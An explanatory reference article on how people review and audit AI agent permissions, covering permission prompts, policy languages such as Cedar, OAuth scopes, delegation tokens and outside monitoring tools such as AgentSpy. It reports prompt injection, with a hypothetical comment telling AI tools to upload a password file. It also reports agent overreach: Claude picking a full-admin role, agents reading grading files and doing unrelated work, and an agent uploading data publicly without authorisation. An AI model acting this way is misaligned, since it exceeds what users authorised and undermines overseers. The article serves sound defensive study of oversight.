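# Can people audit the permissions of AI agents? What interfaces show reviewers and what they miss

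## Agent permissions and the reviewer's task

An AI agent carries out a task by choosing and calling software tools, often over many steps. It can delete a user's old emails, for example, instead of explaining how to do it as a chatbot would. The companies that build agents therefore limit what an agent may do, and most leave part of the decision to a person. This person, the reviewer, grants the agent access before it starts, answers its requests while it works, or reads the record of its work afterwards. The reviewer is often the user who set the task and has other things to do.

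How well a reviewer does this job depends partly on what the screen shows and partly on how the reviewer uses it. A reviewer can approve a harmful action by clicking "yes" without reading an accurate description, or by carefully reading a description that leaves out the harmful part.

### A coding agent with three permissions

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test (a small program that checks whether other code works as it should). The agent reads the test and the code it checks, edits a file, runs the test, reads the error message and tries again. When the test passes, the agent sends the change to the repository, where the team keeps its shared code.

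Each operation the agent requests, such as opening a file, running a command or pushing a change, is a tool call. The language model inside the agent only writes the request. Separate software executes it and can check it first. A permission therefore differs from an instruction. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the program enforces the permission rules whatever the model tries.

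A grant is a permission that the agent holds before it acts, and the scope of a grant is the set of operations and resources it covers. The agent in this example has three grants, which let it read the project, run Python, and push code to a repository. They look alike in a settings file but differ greatly in scope. A reviewer could list every file in the project, but nobody could list everything a Python program might do on the developer's machine, which includes deleting files and sending them elsewhere. The same push can be routine or a leak, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out, because some repositories are private and others are public.

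The developer can refine the grants with standing rules, which are set in advance and apply to every matching tool call. The usual choices are "allow", "ask" and "never". Here the developer might allow reading and the one command that runs the tests, and choose "ask" for every push. Claude Code checks its "never" rules first, then "ask", then "allow", so a broad ban overrides a narrow exception. When an "ask" rule applies, the developer gets a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny that single tool call.

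Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce agent permissions to two questions, what the agent can access and when it must ask. An operating system can enforce limits on access by blocking files and network connections, even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. When the agent must ask, a reviewer has to answer the request.

### Where tools and access come from, and how outsiders interfere

A coding agent may come with built-in tools, but many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026). The application requests a list of tools from a server, receives a name, description and input format for each, and sends a call when the model picks one. The available tools can change during a task, and no central authority verifies that a tool's description matches what it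 does. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it leaves the interface design to application developers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

OAuth is the older standard behind the screen on which a calendar app requests access to a user's calendar. The user signs in with the calendar service and consents, and the app receives a token, a digital pass limited to certain scopes, without learning the password. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) see no great difference in principle when the app is an agent, but they want more care because the agent acts on its own. One reason for care is that the user consents only once, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes in its guide to OAuth, and the agent may act hundreds of calls later in ways the user never pictured. Software can at least limit the token's scopes.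 Under the draft authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, a server specifies which scopes the current request needs so that the application does not request more, a practice security engineers call least privilege.

Text from outside can also misdirect an agent, which is called prompt injection. Agents read instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) treats this weakness as unavoidable. If a stranger has left a comment in the project telling AI tools to upload the password file before running any tests, the coding agent may try to do so, and it has all the permissions it needs. The user, the agent's developer and the repository's owner may all have acted in good faith, and the only visible sign of trouble may be a tool call that makes no sense for the task.

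### Before, during and after

A reviewer can intervene before the agent acts, while it acts, or after it has finished. The reviewer faces the same judgments at each stage (what will happen, whether anyone authorised it, and whether it can be undone), but their difficulty varies considerably.

Before the agent acts, the reviewer sets grants and standing rules, or approves a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, the agent explores the project and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the source until the user accepts. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so the reviewer loses little by refusing. The hard part is predicting what the agent will do. When a developer grants "run Python", the agent has not yet decided which programs to run, so the developer must judge a range of possible actions. The reviewer also creates the authorisation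 at this stage, and so can check the grant only against their own idea of what the task needs.

During the action, the reviewer sees one exact request. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, and a question asking whether to proceed. The answers include yes, no, and yes without asking again for similar commands. The last option creates a standing rule, so a reviewer deciding on one call can also be setting policy for later tasks. Seeing the exact command makes its effects easier to predict, but some uncertainty remains. A test command runs whatever the test file contains, and the agent may have just rewritten that file. The reviewer must also remember what the task was and know which operations can't be undone. Git, which most teams use to track changes to code, can restore an earlier saved version of a file, but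 one of its commands discards work that nobody has saved in Git yet.

After the agent acts, the reviewer reads the trace (the record of the agent's steps, explanations and results) or inspects the finished work. This is normal practice for code. Claude Code has a mode that accepts file edits without a prompt, for developers who prefer to review the changes afterwards. If the record is complete, the reviewer no longer has to predict anything. But any damage has already been done, and it may not be repairable. Late review therefore suits an edit on the developer's own machine much better than a push to a public repository, where strangers may have copied the code before anyone reviews it.

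South and colleagues distinguish auditability from authentication (confirming who an entity is) and authorisation (determining what it may do). They define auditability as the ability of all parties to verify that claims and credentials remain unaltered. A log can be complete and meet that standard but still leave a reviewer unable to tell why the agent opened a certain file. To audit permissions, a person must also be able to understand from the record what happened and whether anyone authorised it.

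### What the task allows and what the user wants

"Should the agent do this?" can be a question about what the task authorises or about what the user prefers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Yan scored actions by task authorisation, meaning whether the assigned task required the action or the action went beyond it, and separately recorded which actions each participant would prefer the assistant to do automatically, do only after asking, or never do. The two can differ, since booking an airport ride the user requested is part of the task, but the user may still want a prompt before any money is spent.

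Preferences also differ between people with identical tasks. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that blocks an agent from sending passport details to any website except recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a traveller who uses a small specialist booking service and too loose for one who never wants an agent to share a passport number, so no product-wide setting suits both.

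Overreach is defined relative to the assigned task, as an action that the task neither required nor authorised. Yan's examples include phoning the airport unasked and looking through the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The call is an extra action and the bank records are extra data, but both could look helpful.

An agent can also overreach without exceeding its permissions. If the coding agent fixes the test and then pushes an unrelated rewrite of the login page, it has used only permissions it holds, so a program that compares tool calls with scopes would find nothing wrong. Anthropic describes an internal case in which the agent instead sought more access than the job needed. Someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude selected a role with full administrative control. An automatic reviewer, a second model that checks tool calls in place of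 a person, detected the mismatch.

People can disagree about which actions a task includes, and this affects every measurement of human review. Of the 34 participants in Yan's study who approved or denied each action themselves, 30 allowed the phone call to the airport. Their clicks on "allow" don't show whether each participant missed that the task never mentioned a call, or noticed and liked the idea.

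### Measuring a reviewer

The catch rate is the share of unsafe or overreaching actions that the reviewer blocks or reports. It means little alone, since a reviewer who denies everything catches everything. The false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer blocks or reports, supplies the missing half. In Yan's group that decided on every action, participants blocked 59.6% of overreach and let through 94.1% of the actions the task required, which makes a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. (Leave out the disputed phone call and the catch rate rises to about 68%.)

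Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell a signal from noise, combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. d′ is based on the idea that every action makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree, and that unsafe actions do so more on average. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both unsafe and acceptable actions, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell unsafe actions from acceptable ones.

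For Yan's group, z(59.6%) is about 0.24 and z(5.9%) is about −1.56, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. This comes from group averages, so it is only a rough guide to any single participant. Reviewers with the same d′ who became suspicious enough to catch 80% of overreach would also block about 17% of the actions they should allow. To catch more overreach without blocking more of those actions, reviewers need a higher d′, which might come from a clearer display, better knowledge of the task, or more attention. The size of the harm doesn't affect d′, so a missed $12 insurance purchase counts the same as a missed deletion.

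Neither rate can be calculated from the share of prompts that users approve, which is the number product companies have most readily available. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts in Claude Code and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. They may well do so, but the figure alone is not enough to show it. Anthropic partly concedes this when it adds that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Consider the results from two hypothetical reviewers who each answer 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are unsafe. The first reads the prompts, while the second denies 3% of them at random.

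| | Unsafe actions denied (of 100) | Acceptable actions denied (of 9,900) | Approval rate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the prompts | 90 | 210 | 97% | 90% | 2.1% | 3.3 |
| Denies at random | 3 | 297 | 97% | 3% | 3% | 0 |

The approval rate mixes three quantities. If p is the share of actions that are unsafe, then

approval rate = 1 − [p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate]

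and one observed number cannot pin down three unknown ones. It can set a ceiling. A reviewer who approves 97% of prompts has denied only 3% of them, so if 10% of the actions were unsafe, the catch rate cannot exceed 30%. With 1% unsafe, as in the table, any catch rate is possible. A high approval rate therefore becomes evidence of poor review only once someone knows how many bad actions were in the stream. Experimenters get around this by planting the bad actions themselves.

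### Who relies on human review

Agent developers still rely on people for the most serious decisions, even as they automate the rest. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automatic reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans. In the same announcement, it recommended that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

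European law relies on people too. The EU's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and those duties now start on 2 December 2027. A coding agent that repairs tests would not normally count as high-risk. Article 14, as currently worded on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine produces. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

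The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the Act's requirement for awareness of automation bias hard to enforce. It also criticises the Act for concentrating on providers, since both a system's design and the setting in which it is used can cause the bias. The word "effectively" in the Act raises a similar difficulty. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that nobody has yet settled when oversight counts as effective, or how to test for it. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and no limit on false alarms.

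## What a permission text can and cannot state

Even an attentive reviewer can learn from a permission only what its wording settles. The coding agent in the earlier example held grants to read the project, to run Python and to push code to a repository. The grant to read is almost complete as written. It names a folder, every file is either inside that folder or outside it, and a program can check each request without knowing anything about the task. A recipient, a maximum amount and an expiry date work the same way. If a permission lets an agent pay one named hotel up to $200 before Friday, the reviewer may find $200 too much but will not misjudge what the rule covers. (The contents of a folder can still surprise. A developer may have left a password file there years ago.)

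The grant to run Python has no such boundary, because a Python program can start any other program on the machine. Anthropic calls rules that allow any Python command, which many Claude Code users have set, "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every shell command. Claude Code ignores these rules when its automatic reviewer is on, because the commands they cover would otherwise skip the check. The settings file doesn't change, and the rules apply again when the user switches to another mode. Anyone who audits the file therefore also needs to know which mode each session ran in.

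Permission to push code falls between these two. It specifies an operation and perhaps a repository, but not which code the agent will send or who can read it there.

### Predicting what a program will do

A permission prompt that displays one finished script seems easier to check than an open-ended grant, since a person or a checking tool could read the script first. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, limits what a checking tool can do. If some programs have a behavioural property, such as sending a file over the network, and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's wording, such as whether it contains the word *send*.

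Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program will upload a file. For any program A that has no network access, we could write a script that runs A and uploads a file once A finishes. By checking the script, the tool would determine whether A ever finishes. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it, so no such tool can exist.

The theorem rules out only a single method that is right about all programs, so a developer can still read a ten-line script and correctly conclude that it only prints a number. A tool can also flag every program that contains a network function, though this raises the false-alarm rate. Many commands that delete or deploy things offer a dry run, which lists the intended changes without making them. For other programs, the developer can run the script in a disposable copy of the project and look at what changed.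 That gives good evidence about one run, but a script that behaves differently on Fridays or when it finds a real password would pass.

Restricting what a program can do often helps reviewers more than predicting what it will do. If the operating system blocks the network and lets the program write to only one folder, the reviewer doesn't have to work out whether it uploads anything. "Run Python offline, with write access to this folder" sets an exact limit, though it leaves open what the program does inside the folder. With any of these methods, the approval is meaningful only if software ensures that the call that runs is exactly the one the reviewer approved.

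### Whether a right can spread

In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved a result related to Rice's theorem, but about permissions rather than programs. They modelled a computer's permissions as a table with a row for each user or running program, a column for each file or other object, and a list of rights in each cell. To change the table, a command first checks that certain rights are present, then carries out a fixed list of operations, which can add or delete a right and create or destroy a row or column. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, Code and Data, becomes their owner, and gives Joe the right to execute Code and read Data.

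A right "leaks" when a command adds it to a cell that did not contain it before. A starting table is "safe" for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. A leak isn't necessarily bad, since Sam cannot share a file without causing one. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing trusted people from the table before asking whether it is safe. The question is then one a reviewer might have: if Sam gives Joe access to this file, could someone Sam doesn't trust end up with access?

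No algorithm can answer this for every system, which is what "undecidable" means. The proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each row of the table stands for one cell of the tape, the rights in the table record the symbols, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. The commands reproduce the machine's moves, and when the machine reaches unused tape, a command creates a new row. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could always tell whether that right leaks could therefore tell whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. The same argument gives a single fixed set of commands for which the question is undecidable, so writing a special checker for each system would not always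 help.

The question becomes decidable when the rules are simpler. Harrison and colleagues show this for systems in which each command performs only one operation. Such a command can create an object or enter a right, but not both, so every new object starts without rights and one of them can stand in for all the others. This limits how long the shortest path to a leak can be. With g kinds of right, s rows and o columns at the start, the number of steps before the leak is at most

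g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1

For three kinds of right and an access matrix with two rows and ten columns, the limit is 100 steps, and an algorithm can search that far. But the class is too narrow to be of much use, because each command can perform only one operation. In the Unix model in "Protection in Operating Systems", creating a file takes two.

The problem is also decidable for systems that can't create anything new, because their tables can take only finitely many forms. But it is then PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe that the worst cases take exponential time.

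Harrison and colleagues note that their result does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe, or finding algorithms that work for a restricted class of systems. The result also matters little for an agent whose permissions stay fixed throughout a task, since there is no spread of permissions to predict. Prediction becomes difficult again when the agent can create accounts, machines or other agents.

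### Policies that software can analyse

Fixed rules in a restricted language are where analysis works best. Customers of Amazon's cloud service write policies that list who may do what to which data, and a policy can contain many rules that interact. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, a tool that turns such a policy into a logical formula. A solver then searches for a request that makes the formula true, or proves that there is none. (SMT, in the title, is the name of this kind of solving.)

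One of their examples has two rules for a university course folder:

1. Everyone may read every file in the folder.
2. Students may not read the file Answer.pdf.

A ban overrides a permission, so the policy allows a request to read a file when

(the file is in the folder) AND NOT (the requester is a student AND the file is Answer.pdf)

To find out whether outsiders can read anything, the analyst adds the condition that the requester is neither a student nor a teaching assistant. The solver has to find only one request that meets every condition, and an outsider's request for Answer.pdf does.

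| Requester | File | Rule 1 allows? | Rule 2 forbids? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Exam.pdf | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Student | Answer.pdf | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Student | ClassRoster.pdf | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Stranger | Answer.pdf | Yes | No | Allowed |

The second rule stops only students from reading the answers, and everyone else can still read them. A lecturer could easily miss this even with both rules in view, because each is clear when read alone.

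Before Zelkova, some customers searched their policies for suspicious patterns, which misses interactions between rules. Others tried to list every possible request, but there were too many. The problem Zelkova solves is also hard in the worst case (PSPACE-complete), because policies can contain wildcards (symbols that stand for any text). But Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answers 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds, so the worst case is a poor guide to how hard it is to check the policies people actually write.

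Amazon later designed a language, Cedar, with this kind of analysis in mind. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, lets a "forbid" rule override any "permit" rule, and leaves out general loops and side effects. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that these restrictions allow every valid policy to be translated exactly into logic, and that the resulting logic problem is always decidable. In their tests, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

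Cedar's tools can also compare an old set of rules with a new one, which seems especially useful for review. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, everyone may create to-do lists and see their own lists, except that interns may not create any. Someone rewrites these two rules as one. The solver then finds a request that the two versions treat differently: an intern named Aaron asks to see his own lists. The old rules allow this and the new rule does not. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), if the solver finds no such request, the two versions are guaranteed to authorise exactly the same requests. The same paper reports that Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during a check, so a ban with such an error has no effect. Cedar therefore comes with a validator that catches most of these errors in advance.

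Amazon Web Services (AWS) now applies Cedar to agents. The AWS Security Blog describes a gateway outside the agent that blocks every tool call unless a policy allows it. For this to work at scale, according to the blog, people must find the policies easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. AWS documentation describes software that drafts Cedar rules from a developer's plain English and flags rules that are too permissive or contain conditions no request could meet. South and colleagues propose similarly translating everyday language into rules that others can audit.

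A solver can prove many properties of a drafted rule, but not that the rule matches what the developer meant, so a person still has to decide which access is acceptable. Amazon has since built a service that lists who outside an account can reach its data and has a person judge each entry, which is probably easier than specifying all acceptable access in advance.

The formula is also limited to the actions that the policy names. If one of these is "run Python", the formula treats it as indivisible. A solver can prove that only one agent may run Python, but the proof doesn't cover what that agent's scripts do.

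### Amounts, recipients and destinations

A policy can be exact and still allow far more than the task requires. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The paper distinguishes the operator, the tool the agent uses (here "transfer"), from the operands, the values it fills in ($100 and Bob). An ordinary OAuth scope covers only the operator, so when the bank asks whether the agent may make transfers, a user who agrees also authorises a transfer of $5,000 to a stranger.

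Finer scopes are of limited help. A scope for transfers of up to $500 still allows a $499 transfer to the wrong person. To distinguish 20 recipients and 10 ranges of amounts, a bank would need 200 scopes for this one tool. Some values also don't exist yet when the user gives permission. If the task is to pay a quarter of the user's balance at Citi, no scope written in advance can contain the amount. Rich Authorization Requests, a proposed extension of OAuth, lets a permission carry exact values, but Sharma and colleagues object that each call would then need its own permission, so the user would again have to confirm every step.

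One proposal is to treat the task itself as the authorisation. Each server involved receives the user's task, and a language model on the server translates it into the call that the server should expect. Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of the Citi balance from an account at Chase. Chase works out that it should expect a request to transfer a quarter of the balance that Citi reports to Citi. Citi signs the balance so that the agent cannot alter it on the way. If Citi reports $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi without asking anyone. If the agent requests a payment of $101, or of $100 to someone else, Chase asks the user.

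In a test, the system accepted all 100 ordinary tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls, which contained changed values, substituted tools or skipped conditions. This is an impressive result, but Sharma and colleagues built the benchmark themselves. They also assume that the user has reviewed the task carefully, that the task is unambiguous, and that the model on each server translates it correctly, which removes some of the hardest parts of the problem. Many everyday tasks aren't that clear, and no translation into expected calls could determine whether the airport phone call in Yan's study was part of the task.

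Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem, because OAuth grants too much even when the task is clear. They are right about OAuth, but a reviewer needs a solution to both problems. For ambiguity, they mainly suggest that the agent restate the task for confirmation, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary.

They also distinguish this kind of authorisation from access control, which sets general limits for every task. A company may cap an agent's payments at $500, but if the user asks the agent to pay $100, it isn't entitled to pay $499. A settings page typically lists the general limits, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong there still hasn't checked whether a given payment was the one the user requested.

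A permission rule can also name a destination exactly without showing who can read what is sent there. A push command usually identifies the repository by a short alias such as "origin". A setting at the hosting service determines whether strangers can read that repository, and its owner can change the setting long after a developer has approved the rule. If the owner changes the repository from private to public, a rule approved for routine pushes will also allow a push that leaks private code.

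Software can look up the missing fact when the agent makes the call, but better wording can't supply it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer now checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. A Cedar rule could contain a similar condition if the application supplies the repository's current status. An interface for human reviewers could show the same fact beside the command.

### Permitted steps that add up to a leak

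An agent may have good reasons to read private files and good reasons to post on a public website. If it has permission for both, it can publish the private files without breaking a rule at any step. A reviewer won't necessarily notice the problem from approval prompts, because the request to read and the request to post can arrive half an hour apart and each looks reasonable by itself. Dangerous combinations are also hard to find in a list of permissions, since 20 permissions form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

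One remedy is to write rules about combinations of permissions. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent hold a permission to read sensitive data or a permission to publish, but not both. A program that checks permissions one at a time would miss a violation, because both are on the allowed list. But a coding agent has to read private code and push its changes somewhere, so banning the pair would stop ordinary work unless the rule also distinguishes private destinations from public ones.

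Information-flow labels are more selective because they follow the data. When the agent reads a private file, software labels the contents "private", and anything computed from them keeps the label. A tool that sends messages outside the company rejects data with this label but accepts other data. Labels can also protect against prompt injection. Software labels text from an unknown web page "untrusted", and a payment tool rejects any recipient that comes from such text. Sharma and colleagues name two research systems, CaMeL and FIDES, that restrict how data from untrusted sources can reach sensitive operations.

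The language model is the weak point because it mixes everything it reads. Once it has read one private file, a cautious system has to treat all the model's later output as private, and will soon block harmless messages. A less cautious system needs some way to tell which sentences drew on the file. People also have to label which sources are private and which destinations are external, so reviewers still have to use judgment, now about the labels.

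For some cases, South and colleagues suggest a simpler separation in which a person's assistant would carry one credential for work and another for private life. Services would refuse actions that cross between the two, such as filling in a personal form with information from work documents. A reviewer could understand this boundary at a glance, though it does not prevent leaks on either side of it.

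### Access that grows during a task

Permissions can also widen after the reviewer has approved them, without anyone editing a rule. Zhu and Wang describe a task that lets an agent spend $20 on one isolated, read-only computer in the cloud. The agent pays the right amount to the right provider, and the receipt is correct. But the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks, which give the agent powers that nobody considered.

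Spending limits miss other cases. An agent could register under four names to get four free workers when the task allowed only one. It could also get a refund on a purchase while the credential that came with the purchase still works.

These are practical versions of the problem that Harrison and colleagues studied, in which commands create new objects and new rights. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that the general question is undecidable, and they restrict their method to types of resource whose powers software can look up. A broker, a program between the agent and the provider, first quarantines the new resource and queries the provider to find out what the resource can actually do. It then checks whether these powers, combined with everything the agent already has, stay within the limits of the task. If they do, the agent can use the resource through the broker but never receives the credential.

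In the designers' tests, the rules accepted all 20 acceptable sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They also ran 18 cases with Docker, which runs software in isolated containers. Both acceptable cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised request to start a container. The designers wrote these cases in advance, so the results show that the mechanism works as intended, but not how often it would meet a situation they had not foreseen. Their proofs assume that every new resource passes through the broker.

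Cloud providers already take a smaller step in this direction. Amazon separates the permission to start a computer from the permission to attach a particular set of powers to it. Someone writes the original grant before the provider delivers the resource, so its text cannot list that resource's powers. The main benefit for reviewers is that a screen can list those powers after delivery and before first use.

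Agents can also pass work to other agents. Suppose a user asks an agent to plan a trip, and this agent hands the hotel search to a specialist agent, which calls a booking service. OAuth lets one party exchange its token for a new one, but Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that the new token contains no record of the original delegation chain. The booking service therefore receives a valid token that doesn't show who started the task or what limits that person set.

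Prakash proposes a token that grows with each hand-over. The user signs the first part, which sets the permissions, the budget, the expiry date and the maximum number of hand-overs. Each agent that passes on the work adds a signed part naming the next agent and the purpose of the hand-over. An agent can narrow the limits but not widen them. If the trip planner gives the hotel agent a budget of $40 and the hotel agent tries to raise it to $60, the token fails verification.

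In Prakash's tests, the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which covered six categories. A reviewer could use such a token to reconstruct who authorised an action, through which agents, and under what limits. The token is weaker evidence of the outcome. The last agent may record the result and the cost, but this is optional, and the agent is reporting on its own work. The signature proves who wrote the record but not that the record is true.

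### Records made outside the agent

To learn what an agent did, a reviewer needs a record that does not depend on the agent. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) explain that the usual trace falls short because its smallest unit is a single action. If an agent runs a script that reads the user's private login keys and uploads them, the trace shows only the command that ran the script, not the files the script opened or the computers it contacted.

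AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated environment and records network traffic and system calls, which are the requests programs make to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. The record covers every program the agent starts, so it includes a script's effects even when the agent's own log leaves them out.

Bühler and colleagues ran an agent on 77 tasks with three language models and repeated each task three times. Among tasks where all three runs passed the tests of the finished work, the agent also did things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases and read the files used for grading in 7%. A reviewer who checked only the finished work would have seen only passing tests. The 18% figure is not a rate of overreach as this reference uses the term, because some unrelated activity, such as an unnecessary look at a harmless file, may bother nobody.

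AgentSpy can also raise alerts. Fixed rules are enough to detect some violations. For example, a single system call proves that a program has read a private key. In tests with malicious instruction packages, the general rules detected four of five categories of attack, and they raised no false alarms in 50 harmless runs. It is harder to check whether the agent did what it should have done. Software can check this only after the run has ended, and Bühler and colleagues report a score that a developer has to interpret.

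The record is complete only for what crosses the machine's boundary. It can show that a program sent data to a certain website, but not what happened to the data there. It also doesn't show what the user wanted. Bühler and colleagues recount a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine but uploaded it to a public text-sharing site, without authorisation, only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. An outside record would have shown the upload at once, but a reviewer would have needed to know the task to see that the upload served no purpose the user had asked for.

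## Permission designs in research proposals and commercial products

A policy language such as Cedar can enforce a rule exactly as written, but few people who use an email assistant will write one. Instead, they click a button, type a sentence or keep the default, and software determines what to enforce. Designs differ in how much of this process a reviewer can see.

Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, then tried out five commercial agents. They describe each system in three layers. Specification is how the user expresses a policy, derivation is how the system turns that input into an internal rule, and enforcement is how it checks the agent's actions against the rule.

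*AC4A* (2026), an access-control system by Reshabh Sharma and Dan Grossman, lets users describe an agent's permissions in ordinary language. For example, a user can type that the agent may see their schedule for July. A language model turns the sentence into a formal permission, which the user can review and edit before adding it. When the agent later tries to open an appointment, functions supplied by the calendar application check whether the permission covers it. If the model wrote a permission for the whole year, the user could notice the error only by reading the formal version, because the typed sentence would still refer only to July.

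The proposals differ widely in what they let users specify. Five give the user nothing to set and have a model predict the policy. Six accept ordinary language, five offer fixed choices, three use security labels, two have structured rules, and one lets users write program code. (AC4A counts twice, since it accepts both sentences and fixed choices.)

Michael and Roesner find three recurring aims: low effort for the user, a specification with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement, which always gives the same answer for the same rule and call. They conclude that no proposal fully combines all three, but their own lists seem to include an exception, a system called FORGE. Its users write policies in ordinary language, a model translates these into a formal language, and Michael and Roesner count the enforcement as deterministic. They may have had a reason to exclude FORGE, but they don't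 give one, so it is safer to say that almost no proposal combines all three. None of the 21 proposals has formally verified enforcement code.

Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions.

Inspecting designs in this way shows which controls exist and, for a working product, what happens when someone uses them. It can't show what share of bad actions reviewers would catch, because nobody in the comparison had to pick out bad actions from good ones.

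### A prompt for every call, or a fixed choice

The simplest design requires the user to approve every call the agent makes. ChatGPT's chat mode came close to this when Michael and Roesner tried it. They had to approve every action that had a permission setting, and they found no way to approve anything in advance.

To prompt users less often, many systems add fixed options, usually some version of "once", "always" and "never", which people know from their phones. Such controls are common in industry. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production and found that each of three mechanisms appeared in at least 14 of them: policies that users specify, approval while the agent works, and configurable scopes.

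An "always" answer creates a standing rule that can be much broader than the request the user approved. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to email a financial report. When the user clicks "Always Allow", many products authorise the email tool to send any attachment to anyone. Some products limit such a rule to a project folder, but this may control only when the rule applies, not what the tool can access. A search tool allowed in the sales folder can still search the entire home directory while the agent is working on the sales project.

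### Rules about values, and the smallest sufficient scope

Progent, which Tianneng Shi and colleagues released in 2025, has structured rules that can cover a tool's arguments as well as its name. A rule could allow the email tool only for recipients at one company. The user also selects one of three responses to a violation. Progent uses ordinary code to enforce each rule exactly as written, so the reviewer can see the exact rule being enforced. But the reviewer has to read a technical rule language and know what each tool and argument does. Yan raises this objection to a group of such systems, which define permissions mainly in units that suit developers. For example, a traveller may understand "don't spend my money" without knowing which of 40 tools can spend it.

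MiniScope, a 2025 proposal by Jinhao Zhu and colleagues, tries to spare users this work. It reconstructs the hierarchy of permissions from a service's OAuth settings and uses a solver to find the smallest set of privileges the task needs. The solver handles integer linear programs, in which the unknowns are whole numbers. A simple version of the problem gives each scope i a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the agent gets the scope and 0 if it doesn't, and a weight wᵢ for how much access the scope provides. The solver then minimises

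w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

on the condition that at least one granted scope covers every tool call the task needs. The weights matter. If a task involves reading messages and writing drafts, one scope for full access to the mailbox would cover both calls, and a solver that only counted scopes would choose it over two narrow ones.

A reviewer who sees the result knows that the agent's scopes are no broader than the expected calls require, but not whether those calls are a sensible way to do the task. A scope for sending email also still covers every recipient. Accounts of MiniScope differ on how much the user does. Li and colleagues write that it leaves users out of consent decisions, whereas Michael and Roesner list it among the systems with fixed choices.

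### Reusing an approval within limits

Li and colleagues propose Conleash, a system that offers permission options between "once" and "always". When an agent asks to search for prices, the user might choose between allowing access to the current file and to the folder /project/sales/. If the user picks the folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of /home/ prompts the user again.

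To make this comparison, Conleash describes every tool call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does (read, write, delete, execute a program or start a new process). An earlier approval covers a new call when

(the source is within the approved source) AND (the destination is within the approved destination) AND (the sensitivity is within the approved sensitivity) AND (the effects are among the approved effects)

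Suppose the user has approved reading ordinary files in the sales folder. Reading another ordinary file there meets all four conditions. Editing it fails the fourth, and reading a file the user has marked as sensitive fails the third. When several rules cover a call, the most specific one applies. If equally specific rules conflict, Conleash asks the user.

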